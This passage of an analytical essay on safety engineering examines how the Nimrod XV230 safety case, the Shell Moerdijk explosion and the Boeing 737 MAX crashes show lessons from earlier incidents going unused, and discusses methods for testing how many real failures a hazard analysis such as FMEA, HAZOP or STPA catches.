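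Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the fire to design flaws from three periods. Hawker Siddeley fitted a "cross-feed" duct, which carried hot air, in about 1969. British Aerospace added a supplementary cooling pack, with another hot duct, in about 1979, and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Fuel most probably overflowed during refuelling, collected in a compartment beside a fuel tank and ignited on the hot ducting there.

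Those who prepared the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005 had a chance to find this combination. BAE Systems, the successor of British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases, an MOD project team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The fire hazard from the ducts was listed as Hazard H73, but BAE Systems did not assess it properly and left it "Open" and "Unclassified". According to the executive summary, the company left 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified; some, like H73, were both. The MOD team then dealt with the outstanding risks and rated H73 "Tolerable", which in Haddon-Cave's judgement it plainly was not.

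There had been warnings. Haddon-Cave's (2013) speech on the lessons of the inquiry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, mentioned fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that had raised no alarm. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts from the Review that Harrier and Tornado aircraft had also leaked fuel, but that nobody asked what this meant for aircraft of similar design.

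The clearest warning came on 22 November 2004, when a check after a flight found that part of the cooling pack's duct had failed on another Nimrod, XV227. The defence minister Adam Ingram told Parliament in 2007 that an RAF inquiry had blamed corrosion and recommended new ducts for the whole fleet. Da4orce copied out his answer in *Nimrod Information*, a thread on a pilots' forum. Another post in the same thread contains what appears to be more of the official table of recommendations and responses. According to that table, the inquiry also asked for a system to warn of hot-air leaks, but this was rejected. The reasons given were that the failure was "an isolated incident", that it had occurred in the only part of the system where a leak would go undetected, and that the old duct had lasted 25 years without a fault. Installing the warning system would also have taken several years, and the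 aircraft was due to retire early in the next decade.

Cost and delay are legitimate considerations for an old aircraft. But the table also gives the remark about the undetected leak as a reason to do nothing more about detection, even though it describes the same kind of gap as the missing detector on the branch line. The RAF repaired the part that had broken, and the new ducts made another rupture less likely, but an intact duct could still be hot enough to ignite fuel.

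A duct rupture like the one on XV227 probably did not cause the fire on XV230. Haddon-Cave considered whether a failed duct had damaged a fuel coupling, but thought this much less likely than an overflow or an ordinary leak. He still called the rupture a missed "wake up call", with good reason, because it involved the same ducts as H73 and happened while the safety case was being prepared. Human Factors 101 goes a little far in saying that nobody considered what the failure meant for the fleet, since the RAF inquiry had recommended new ducts for all the aircraft, but the criticism seems fair when applied to the safety case.

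The people responsible for the safety case believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it sounded, because the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, so by 2005 the fleet had at most about 16 years' experience with all three design flaws together. A long period without a catastrophe also does not rule out a future one. According to Human Factors 101, the Review observes that the space shuttle Challenger and the Piper Alpha oil platform could both have been judged safe from their incident records the day before they were destroyed.

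Nobody had analysed the smaller incidents together either. *XV230 Chapter 13*, a chapter of the Review, criticises managers for not monitoring trends in leaks or analysing past duct failures. Without that work, each leak looked like a maintenance job, and nobody had much evidence to weigh against the 25 fault-free years.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had deliberately concealed from the MOD how many hazards remained open or unclassified. The MOD team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and did not read the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of them. If a safety case's owners and their adviser have hardly read it, an incident report is unlikely to lead them to change it.

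FlightGlobal reports that after the crash the RAF limited the fuel in one of the Nimrod's tanks and stopped using the hot-air pipe to the cooling pack. The RAF later suspended air-to-air refuelling for all Nimrods when another suffered a major fuel leak in flight and had to divert to Kandahar. A coroner wanted the whole fleet grounded until the RAF had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave disagreed, arguing that the coroner had misunderstood what it means to make a risk as low as reasonably practicable.

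### Do safety cases encourage people to confirm safety?

Some of the criticism applies to safety cases in general. The people preparing the Nimrod's safety case set out to show that the aircraft was safe, and Haddon-Cave compared their search through old design documents to archaeology. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists "prior assumptions of safety" among the common shortcomings. Haddon-Cave recommended that the MOD bring the work in-house, make it more focused and call the documents "Risk Cases", so that their writers would start by looking for risks.

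Leveson regards the Nimrod as typical and puts much of the blame on timing. Engineers often analyse safety when most of the design is complete. By then, a serious problem would be so expensive to correct that everyone involved is under pressure not to find one, and the assurance work becomes a formality. She would prefer engineers to identify the safety requirements before there is a detailed design. The law may add to the pressure. One reason the MOD gives for having a safety case is that common law gives written evidence more weight than verbal testimony, so a project team that expects to defend itself in court has a motive to write a reassuring document.

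Defenders of safety cases can reply that an incident can refute a claim only if somebody has made it. An engineer who only feels that an aircraft is safe can dismiss repeated leaks as bad luck. If she has written that no leaking fuel can reach a hot duct, a single fuel leak onto a hot duct proves her wrong, and anyone who reads the safety case and the incident report can see it. The written argument also remains after the people who wrote it have left, which the MOD considers useful because its staff change jobs so often.

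This reply is sound, but it applies only to claims precise enough to be wrong. Labelling H73 "Open" or "Unclassified" makes no claim about it, so the rupture on XV227 could not contradict either label. "Tolerable" is little better unless the authors state which safeguards they rely on and how often they expect those safeguards to fail. An author who wants the system to pass can keep the wording vague, or can write a precise claim and then dismiss the first counterexample as an isolated incident. Someone with no stake in the approval therefore has to compare new incidents with the claims, and needs enough authority to reopen those claims.

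British authorities have kept safety cases but now warn people about the pitfalls. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) includes an appendix on the Nimrod's shortcomings in its guide for inspectors, and *MASSC Issue 3*, a military manual on safety cases for air systems, uses the Nimrod in its chapter on common pitfalls. These warnings may not make the people who write safety cases more critical. The RAF would not necessarily have been better off without a safety case for the Nimrod, because the last of the three design flaws had already been in place, uncorrected, for more than a decade before anyone started writing one.

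## Why do incidents already on record fail to reach the next analysis?

The RAF knew about the ruptured duct on Nimrod XV227 while its own ministry and contractors were preparing the safety case, so secrecy cannot explain why the incident had so little effect. Lessons often go unused in this way inside one organisation, or in databases anyone can search. Trevor Kletz, a British specialist in chemical process safety, opened a 1993 book by arguing that industrial accidents happen because people fail to use the knowledge they have, not because they lack it. *Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* (Wood, Koutelos and colleagues, 2022) quotes him and concludes that the industry still has the same problem.

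### How a lesson disappears

After the near miss on the solvent tank, the operator may never file a report. Wood and colleagues list fear of punishment, stress and lack of time among the barriers to learning in companies that have had major accidents.

An incident record may stop at "Alarm failed, alarm replaced". Organisation theorists call this single-loop learning, in which people correct the fault without questioning the thinking behind it. In double-loop learning, they also question the policy or assumption that allowed the fault, such as a cut in the maintenance budget. Leveson similarly distinguishes the events in an accident from the conditions that produced them and the reasons why the organisation tolerated those conditions. The events are usually peculiar to one accident, so a record that covers only them is of little use to another plant. Better investigations today will not fix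 the records already in the databases.

Even a good record can be kept where designers do not look. The record of the alarm's failure may be in the maintenance department's files, while the engineers designing the next tank work from drawings and standards. The European Union, France, Germany and Japan have set up public databases of industrial accidents, but these differ in language and in how they classify equipment and causes. An engineer who wants every known case of a stuck level alarm therefore has to search each one separately, using different terms. Wood and colleagues recommend a common vocabulary and see promise in software that extracts causes from the text of reports, but these would help only engineers who think to search.

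An engineer who finds the record may decide that it does not apply to her plant. Often she will be right, and nobody could redesign a plant after every incident elsewhere. But dismissing an incident is dangerous when her reason for doing so is a belief that the incident contradicts.

Finally, people forget why a safeguard was added if the procedure doesn't refer to the incident behind it. For example, an engineer might add a monthly alarm test to a procedure after a near miss and retire six years later. Her successor, who wants a shorter procedure, might see that the alarm has passed the test 70 times and delete the test without knowing about the near miss, even though it is still on record.

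### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

Several of these breakdowns occurred together at Moerdijk. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* restates the findings of the Dutch Safety Board's 2015 report and adds the questions the Board left unanswered. She wrote it for a European exercise comparing methods of accident analysis.

The plant made styrene monomer and propylene oxide, two ingredients of plastics and other products. In Unit 4800, liquid trickled down through two reactors filled with catalyst pellets. Every three or four years the staff replaced the pellets and restarted the unit. They circulated ethylbenzene to wet the pellets, heated it, then treated the catalyst with hydrogen.

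On the evening of 3 June 2014, the operators began heating after about 45 minutes of circulation. The flow of ethylbenzene to the second reactor became unstable, and too little nitrogen was flowing to spread the liquid evenly, so some catalyst pellets stayed dry. The ethylbenzene reacted with barium chromate in these pellets, and no liquid carried the heat away. The pellets grew hot enough for a second reaction, with copper oxide, which released gas. The reactors had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots. The line to the flare was closed, and the pressure rose from 7 bar to at least 93 bar within about two minutes. The second reactor exploded, and a separation vessel exploded 20 seconds later. The blast and the burning pellets injured two people working nearby, and some debris landed 800 metres away.

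Shell's belief that this could not happen went back to a 1977 test, in which its engineers heated ethylbenzene to 130°C with the catalyst then in use and found no reaction. The result applied only to that catalyst. In 1999 and 2000 the company compared products from three manufacturers and chose G22-2, which it considered a "drop in" replacement that needed no changes to equipment or procedures. Those tests concentrated on normal production and did not expose the catalysts to ethylbenzene. In 2011 the manufacturer changed its process, after which G22-2 contained considerably more hexavalent chromium. The manufacturer did not point this out, because the new product still met the agreed specification, although a careful reader could have inferred the change from the safety information sheet. When Shell Moerdijk screened the new catalyst for risks in 2014, it assumed the properties were unchanged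 and ran no laboratory tests.

Three safety studies could have exposed the mistake.

| Study | What the analysts covered | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Desk Safety Review, 1997 | Failures during production and during the hydrogen treatment | The heating phase, which they considered low risk |
| Integrated Safety Report, 2000 | Ten scenarios for the plant, the number required by law | Any scenario in Unit 4800 |
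| Reactive Hazard Assessment, 2010–2011 | Substances in the plant, mainly for their effect on the environment | Conditions inside the reactor, and whether ethylbenzene could react with the catalyst |

The analysts in the last study did not ask whether ethylbenzene could react with the catalyst, although they had evidence that it might. A safety sheet stated that ethylbenzene reacts strongly with oxygen, which the catalyst contained, and their reference books described reactions between many hydrocarbons and chromium oxide. Marion den Hollander, a senior safety engineer at Shell, later gave the same explanation for why the company had not tested for this reaction, according to KIVI's *Boom what happened*, an account of her talk to Dutch engineers. Shell had considered the liquid inert. Because that belief determined which tests Shell ran, the tests could not show that it was wrong.

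Shell also had evidence from operation. In 1999, a month after the Moerdijk plant first started up, staff fed in hydrogen too quickly and set off a runaway reaction, which speeds up as its own heat builds. Shell investigated and added temperature protection, but still maintained that a runaway could not occur in these reactors. The incident was only indirect evidence about ethylbenzene because it had a different trigger.

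The other incident was much closer to the accident. At Shell's plant in Nanhai, China, which had the same design, a runaway began during the heating phase and raised the temperature many hundreds of degrees above the design limit for the Moerdijk reactors. Aerossurance's *Moerdijk Explosion* dates it to 2010, while Leveson gives 2010 in some places and 2011 in others. The plant escaped an explosion partly because a pump failure happened to help and partly because the line to the flare was open early enough. The operators suspected ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak and mainly recommended modifying the hydrogen system.

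Shell had thus recorded a cause, but probably the wrong one. An engineer at Moerdijk who followed the conclusion would have checked the hydrogen system but not the heating phase. In *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure*, a summary for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, Marsh (2023) lists the inadequate investigation of the sister plant's incident among the root causes of the 2014 accident. The temperature should have prompted more questions whatever the cause, since the designers had considered such heat impossible. The investigators also recommended reassessing the use of a single central pump, which made the flows hard to control. Shell does not appear to have done so, and the pump contributed to the 2014 accident.

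Information also disappeared from the start-up instructions. The designers had specified a heating rate of 30°C an hour and a minimum flow of nitrogen. The operators who wrote the instructions found the design book too intricate to use, so they based the 2014 version on the one from 2011, which was based on the one from 2007. Over these revisions, people trying to keep the document short removed both figures because they thought them inessential. The crew in 2014 agreed on a heating rate of 50°C an hour. Neither the panel operator nor his team leader had restarted this unit after a change of catalyst. These restarts are three or four years apart, which is long enough for experienced people to move on.

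Keeping the old figures would have helped less than one might expect, because the design figure for nitrogen flow was itself much too low. It was 475 kilograms an hour, and the flow on the night was 240, but Shell calculated after the accident that the reactor needed about 1,700.

### What the Moerdijk investigation left open

The Board established that Shell did not use the lessons of 1999 and Nanhai in new risk analyses for the plant, but it did not establish why. Leveson asks whether the safety managers at Moerdijk knew about Nanhai, whether anyone was responsible for sending such reports to sister plants, and whether Shell had written down its assumption about the catalyst. The remedy depends on the answers. If the report never arrived, Shell needed a better way of distributing reports. If the managers read it and saw nothing relevant, better distribution would not have helped, and they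 needed someone who did not share their belief about the catalyst.

The evidence fits the second explanation somewhat better. Engineers and managers told the Board that an ethylbenzene explosion in this unit had been unimaginable to them, and Moerdijk's own runaway in 1999 had not shaken their confidence. Den Hollander concluded that design teams should let outsiders help review their experiments, which fits this explanation. The Board recommended paying particular attention to risks that Shell had previously ruled out.

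Leveson suspects a "compliance culture" in which Shell fixed whatever inspectors found but did little to look for problems itself. This is plausible, but the Board hardly examined the culture at Moerdijk. The only survey of safety culture in the four years before the accident covered 28 of more than 800 employees, all of them at one management meeting. Inspectors had rated the site's safety management among the best in the region and recorded a single violation between 2010 and 2014. But they had examined how the site identified hazards only once in five years, scored it "moderate", and not returned to check. A Dutch court later fined the company €2.5 million for failing to take sufficient measures (NL Times, *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion*, 2019).

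### The Boeing 737 MAX between its two accidents

The investigators at Nanhai probably misunderstood the incident. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the manufacturer and the regulator identified the dangerous behaviour within days, but a second one crashed less than five months later.

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It activated when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, and it used only one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610. The pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

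Boeing had considered unintended activation of MCAS in its hazard assessment. It rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter the stabiliser's movement, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in September 2019. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but did not simulate a failed sensor, which would also have shaken the control column and produced false warnings about speed and altitude. The simulator pilots therefore did not face several problems at once, as the Lion Air crew did. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives added in a 2020 report that Boeing had assumed a reaction time of four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic.

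The Lion Air aircraft had suffered the same fault on its previous flight. That crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser and landed safely. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, the crew's entry in the maintenance log mentioned the warnings about speed and altitude but not the shaking control column or the use of the cut-off switches. A fuller entry might have kept the aircraft on the ground, but the engineers worked on the symptoms in the log and it took off again the next morning.

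On 7 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, responded to the crash with an emergency directive. It ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual telling pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. In December FAA staff estimated that without a correction to MCAS there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. Authorities around the world grounded the fleet within days.

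The calculation's fifteen crashes over several decades amount to one every few years, so it didn't predict a second accident by March. Regulators also routinely accept a temporary measure while a manufacturer works on a permanent one. The weakness was in the measure the FAA chose, a directive that worked only if pilots recognised the problem and reacted correctly amid a confusing set of alarms. The Lion Air crash had already cast doubt on whether they would. The preliminary Ethiopian report describes the crew switching off the electric power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, and then being unable to move it by hand. The NTSB later objected that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance, but a safeguard that depended on nearly perfect performance was a poor choice after the Lion Air crash.

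The NTSB's 2019 report, which came after both accidents, recommended that manufacturers re-examine this kind of assumption about pilots in other airliners too. This is the search for the extent of cause that the IAEA recommends for nuclear plants.

### How much do companies learn from their incidents?

Moerdijk and the 737 MAX are well known because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often lessons are lost. Wood and colleagues face the same difficulty because they argue from the research literature and four accidents between 2013 and 2020. They match each accident with lessons that earlier public reports already contained. For example, the danger of contaminated ammonium nitrate was well documented before the fertiliser explosion at West, Texas, in 2013. The need to supervise contractors and control hot work, such as cutting and welding, was also well documented before the 2016 fire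 at BASF's Ludwigshafen site.

These examples show that publishing a lesson does not ensure that anyone applies it. They do not give a failure rate, because nobody counted the plants where staff read the same reports and avoided an accident. An accident that matches an old lesson also does not show whether the company never saw the lesson, rejected it, or accepted it but failed to act. Wood and colleagues mainly blame "command and control" leadership, which they think discourages questions, and they want chief executives to take personal responsibility for learning. Part of their support comes from an empirical study led by Cowley, one of the four authors, so independent evidence would be welcome.

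In his doctoral thesis, *Methodology for Assessing Learning from Incidents*, Jacobsson (2011) tried to measure the losses directly. He used data from the incident databases of six Swedish companies and from MARS, the European Commission's database of major accidents.

For the companies, he divided learning into five steps: reporting, analysis, decision, implementation and follow-up. He scored each incident on each step against written requirements, so one can see where a company's process is weak. For example, a company might report diligently and carry out every action but never check whether the actions worked.

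His other main measure compares what a company learned with what it could have learned. The level of learning depends on how widely the company applied the lesson, how much the organisation changed, and how long the change was likely to last. He estimated the potential learning by looking for the incident's underlying causes. For the solvent tank, replacing the alarm would count as a low level of learning. If the underlying cause was a faulty test schedule, correcting it for the whole site would count as a higher level. With invented scores of 1 for replacing the alarm and 4 for correcting the schedule, a company that only replaced the alarm would have used a quarter of the incident's potential. He also allowed for unreported incidents, since a company can look good on this ratio by recording only the few cases it handles well.

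Jacobsson found that the companies often learned far less than they could have. Analysis and follow-up were the weakest steps, though the companies differed widely. Poor analysis is to be expected if records tend to stop at the technical cause, and poor follow-up means companies may not notice when a correction has lapsed.

The ratio depends heavily on the assessor's judgement of what an incident could have taught, which hindsight can inflate. Jacobsson developed the methods and applied them himself, although a co-author repeated the work on the MARS data. He validated them mainly through expert opinion and feedback from the participating companies, which is weaker evidence than showing that companies with high scores later had fewer accidents. Six companies in one country would be too few to show that. An older study by Kjellan (1982), cited by Leveson, compared companies with high and low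 accident rates. It found that the quality of the safety information system was the second most important difference between them, after senior management's concern for safety. However, good management in general could explain both the better information systems and the lower accident rates.

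## How can one test whether an analysis catches failures that have already happened?

Jacobsson measured how much companies learned after an incident. One can also count how many past incidents the analysts had foreseen in the hazard analysis. These incidents provide an outside standard because they show some of the ways the system actually fails.

The measure is coverage, the share of known failures that the analysis identified:

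coverage = (known failures that the analysis identified) / (all known failures)

Researchers can count either whole incidents or their contributing causes, and the results may differ. Suppose a solvent tank overflowed because the flow controller failed, the alarm had stuck and the operator was on the telephone. An FMEA team that had listed the first two faults on separate rows would have covered two of the three causes, but would not have considered the combination that made the tank overflow.

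### Comparing a finished analysis with incident records

The most direct test is to look for each recorded incident in a finished analysis. This tests the analysis that an organisation relies on, including the effects of any haste or lack of expertise. Because those effects are included, a poor result does not show whether the method or the team was at fault.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data*, applied this test to stereotactic body radiation therapy, which treats tumours with a few large, precisely aimed doses of radiation. A group of doctors, physicists, treatment planners and IT staff worked through a map of the planning process and listed 63 failure modes. The researchers then searched their department's incident system, which had been running for two and a half years, and found 33 near misses that concerned planning. The two sources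 together gave 76 different failures, so the counts were:

| | In the incident reports | Not in the incident reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the FMEA | 20 | 43 | 63 |
| Not in the FMEA | 13 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 33 | unknown | unknown |

Coverage was therefore 20/33, or 61 per cent. With only 33 incidents, the 95 per cent interval from sampling error alone is roughly 44 to 75 per cent.

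Yang and colleagues report that FMEA missed 17 per cent of the failures, but it missed 39 per cent of those that had actually happened. They divided the 13 missed failures by all 76, including 43 that came from the FMEA and had no matching incident. Only the other 33 had happened. Counting failures without incidents makes the FMEA look better as its list grows. If the team had added another 100 failures that nobody had ever reported, the figure would have fallen from 17 to 7 per cent without the team having foreseen one more incident.

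The team rated each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, and multiplied the three numbers to get a risk score. The 13 missed failures ranked in the lower half of all the failures, and their severity was significantly lower (p = 0.02). That is somewhat reassuring, but a conference abstract on the same project, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), places the missed failures in the "middle half" and reports that staff had registered three of them as severe or critical. The scoring method can also keep a severe failure out of the top quarter of the FMEA's failures, where scores started at 60. A failure with a severity of 9 that is rare (2) and easy to detect (2) scores only 36.

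The incidents in this study were on record before the researchers made the comparison, so members of the FMEA team may have remembered some of them. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, avoided most of that problem by starting with a finished FMEA and collecting new reports for 15 months. Of 133 relevant reports, 91 matched a failure mode that the analysts had listed, so coverage was 68 per cent. But 68 of those 91 reports concerned a single failure mode, a missing or wrongly drawn outline of an organ that the radiation should spare. If each kind of failure counts once, the analysts had foreseen 11 and missed 16, and coverage falls to 41 per cent. The 68 per cent figure is more useful for judging how much of the daily trouble the analysis explains, while the 41 per cent figure is a better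 guide to how well the analysts searched.

### Estimating the failures that nobody has found

Coverage concerns only known failures, but the same counts allow a rough estimate of the total number of failures. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked. If a tenth is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake.

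In the radiotherapy study, the FMEA is the first catch and the incident reports are the second. The FMEA contained 20 of the 33 reported failures. If it also contained 20/33 of all the failures that exist, the total is

63 × 33 / 20 ≈ 104.

The analysts and the people reporting incidents had found 76 between them, so about 28 would remain that neither group had noticed. Even if chance were the only source of error, the total could be anywhere from about 80 to 125.

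This capture-recapture estimate assumes that a failure's presence in the FMEA makes it neither more nor less likely to appear in the incident reports. That is doubtful, because both sources draw on staff from the same department, and a conspicuous failure is easy both to imagine and to report. Suppose there are really 200 failures, 90 of them conspicuous and 110 obscure. The analysts find 60 of the conspicuous ones and the incident reports contain 30, with 20 in common. Each source also includes three obscure failures, none of them shared. The totals are again 63, 33 and 20, so the formula again gives 104, little more than half the true number, and nobody could detect the error from the counts alone.

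The estimate can also be too high, because the lists will overlap too little if analysts concentrate on rare disasters while staff mostly report everyday slips. The lower severity of the 13 missed failures suggests that some of this happened here. The estimate of 104 therefore indicates that the combined list is probably incomplete, but it is too uncertain to show how many failures a department still has to find.

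### Asking judges what a method would have found

Many plants with well-documented incidents have no HAZOP or STPA to compare the incidents with. In such cases, researchers can ask experts whether a given method would have revealed each incident.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. They broke the incidents down into contributing factors and assessed whether HAZOP, FMEA or either of two other methods would have identified each factor if applied to the whole plant. They judged that a little over half of the factors would have been identified.

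This design is cheap and lets a researcher compare several methods on the same incidents, including incidents at plants that no longer exist. It can show which kinds of cause a method does not cover. For example, if no step of FMEA covers shift changes, judges can see that from the procedure. It gives much weaker evidence that a team would have found a cause that the method does cover. A HAZOP team can apply the guide word "more" to the level in the tank and still fail to think of the stuck gauge as a cause.

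Hindsight makes this worse, because people who know what happened tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was. The National Academies' *Post-Incident Retrospective Process Assessment*, a chapter on investigating chemical accidents, warns that people find it hard even to recognise what they learned only after the event. It recommends looking at the hazard analyses of similar facilities. If analysts there had anticipated the same chain of events, it was probably foreseeable, but if none had, the people judging the analysis should distrust their feeling that it was obvious.

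This check is better than relying on the judges' confidence, but it requires access to other companies' analyses. Judges could also write down the rows they expect from a method before they read about the incident, but that is so close to doing the analysis blind that they might as well do a full blind analysis.

### Blind tests

In a blind test, analysts study a system without knowing about an incident that has already happened in it. The organisers give them the drawings and procedures from before the incident, then compare the finished analysis with the incident record. Of the test designs discussed here, this comes closest to showing designers whether a team using the method would have found the problem in time.

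In the NRC's 2022 conference session *Hazard Analysis for Nuclear Automation*, John Thomas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described blind tests of STPA. In one case, a nuclear plant had installed digital modules from two suppliers so that one supplier's mistake would not affect both. The modules passed their reviews and tests. Months later, they interacted in a way that nobody had checked, which led to a significant event even though neither module had broken down. Engineers who did not know about the event then used STPA to examine the modules' shared function and, according to Thomas, found the flaw. He reported similar results from several teams at different utilities. Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

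One success in a blind test proves very little about coverage. If a method catches a share *c* of all incidents, it will catch *n* randomly chosen incidents in a row with a probability of *c* to the power *n*. The lowest coverage that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one for which this probability is 5 per cent:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Incidents tested, all caught | 95 per cent lower bound on coverage |
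|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

A method that finds only one incident in 20 would pass a test on a single incident 5 per cent of the time, so one pass cannot rule out such a poor method. A method that finds ten out of ten past incidents could still miss a quarter of all incidents, because the 95 per cent lower confidence bound on its detection rate is only 74 per cent. If it missed one of the ten, that bound would fall to 61 per cent.

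The sample size in such a test is the number of incidents, not the number of teams. If ten teams all find the same flaw, that is good evidence that other teams would find it too, but it is still only one flaw, and it may have been an easy one. Thomas mentioned more than a dozen nuclear cases. A dozen successes would give a lower bound of 78 per cent on the share of incidents the analysis catches, provided that the cases were a fair sample of nuclear incidents, which there is reason to doubt.

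Organisers can also create the failures themselves. The NRC and its partners did something similar for human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely operators are to make mistakes. They compared several methods with the performance of real crews facing accidents in a research simulator in Halden, Norway. A simulator can supply as many cases as the budget allows, and analysts can't already know how the accidents turned out. But organisers can only simulate accidents they have thought of, while analysts most need help with the ones nobody would have thought of, which real incidents may include.

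### Parallel analyses of the same system

If two teams analyse the same system separately and get very different results, at least one has missed something or listed things that do not matter. This test needs no incidents, so a company can run it before the system has operated. NuScale, a developer of small nuclear reactors, set up a separate group to do a second hazard analysis of its reactor's protection system. Paul Butchart, who had worked on the original analysis, told the NRC session that he had no part in the second one and had not seen its results.

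Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran such a test at a London service for patients on the blood thinner warfarin. They formed two teams of five with the same mix of pharmacists, administrators and software developers. One team used a version of FMEA adapted to health care, and the other used SWIFT, which is structured brainstorming built on "what if" questions. Both teams had the same facilitators and the same diagram of the work. The FMEA team listed 72 risks and the SWIFT team listed 61, and fewer than half of the risks on either list appeared on the other.

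The difference could come from the methods, the different people on each team, or the length of the sessions, since the FMEA session lasted six hours and the SWIFT session two. With only one team per method, there is no way to separate these explanations. In a later American study of human reliability analysis, the NRC had several teams apply each method, so the effect of the analysts could be separated from that of the method. If three HAZOP teams differ from one another as much as they differ from three STPA teams, the choice of method probably matters less than the choice of people.

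For his dissertation *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), Suokas had separate analysts study the same object, then compared their results with those of other methods and with actual accidents. He also considered how many accidents and days of absence lay behind the differences, which helps to distinguish important omissions from trivial ones.

The comparison with accidents is necessary because two teams can agree and both be wrong. Thomas told the NRC session that programmers who work independently tend to make similar mistakes because they share assumptions, training and gaps in experience. Hazard analysts presumably do too. At Moerdijk, two teams that both believed ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst would have agreed with each other and been wrong.

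### What can distort the result

The analysts can learn the answer in several ways. The drawings may show a second alarm that the owner fitted after the incident, or a team member may have heard about the incident from a colleague. A facilitator who knows the answer can reveal it by lingering on one valve. Even if the team learns only that something went wrong in this system, they know there is something to find.

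Good practice makes it more likely that the incidents used to test an analysis have already informed it. The *TG100 Implementation Guide* from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine advises FMEA teams to start from their own incident system. This should produce a better FMEA, but nobody can then use the same incidents to test it. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) compared an FMEA of lung radiotherapy with incidents from the two years up to March 2019. The facilitator had drafted most of the list of failure modes from earlier risk assessments and his own understanding of the process. Any incident that had influenced those earlier assessments would have been more likely to appear in the FMEA.

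Vague entries can also inflate coverage, because an entry such as "operator error" matches many different incidents. Gilmore and Rowbottom acknowledge that their 36 failure modes were fairly coarse. "Planner produces an undeliverable plan" was a single entry, although many different mistakes could lead to one. Suokas and Pyy expected the methods to cover management and information factors mainly at a general level and less often in the form specific to the incident. Whether a factor covered only in general terms counts as found depends on how strict the judges are.

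Judges can disagree even about fairly specific entries. When two members of Potts's team independently matched the risks on their lists, their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.48 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This was partly because one list had "unaware of patient transport needs" and the other had a failure to notice any special needs. The researchers added a category for partial matches and discussed the rest until they agreed. A study can then report coverage with and without the partial matches. If six of the 20 matches in the stereotactic study had been only partial (an invented number), strict coverage would have been 14/33, or 42 per cent. Matching the list against incidents from an unrelated system would also help, because many matches there would mean that the entries are too vague or the judges too lenient.

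The choice of incidents can determine which of two methods looks better. Suppose each method catches 60 of 100 incidents, with no tendency to catch the same ones. A researcher tries the second method on only the 40 incidents that the first missed, and it catches 24. The second method then looks far better, with 24 successes to none, although the two are equally good. Testing the first method on the second's misses would have favored the first by the same margin.

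This matters for the nuclear tests of STPA, because in the case of the two suppliers the flaw had already escaped the plant's usual reviews. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, similarly reports that NRC staff learning STPA found real flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. These results are a good reason to use STPA alongside the older methods, as Thomas recommends. But they cannot show that it would do better as a replacement, because nobody tried it on a representative sample of the incidents that the older methods would have caught. The NRC staff were also unsure how much the quality of an STPA depends on the competence of the people doing it, so success with an expert facilitator may not carry over to an ordinary project.

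Incident records are a biased sample. *Incident Learning and Failure-Mode-and-Effects-Analysis Guided Safety Initiatives in Radiation Medicine* mentions under-reporting and that some staff groups report more readily than others. If physicists report and doctors do not, a test will mostly measure how well the analysts foresaw the problems that physicists report. Kornek and colleagues thought their department's reporting rate was too low, and 12 of their 23 original failure modes never appeared in a report. They could not tell whether the safeguards were working or staff were not reporting the failures.

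The reporting screens may also have affected the result. Staff saw a button for each failure mode in the FMEA and one more for a new issue, which made predicted failures easier to report. But when there were too many buttons, some people skipped them and chose "new issue" to save time. Safety officers reassigned such reports when they found a suitable failure mode, which should have corrected some of the misfiled reports but not the tilt toward predicted failures.

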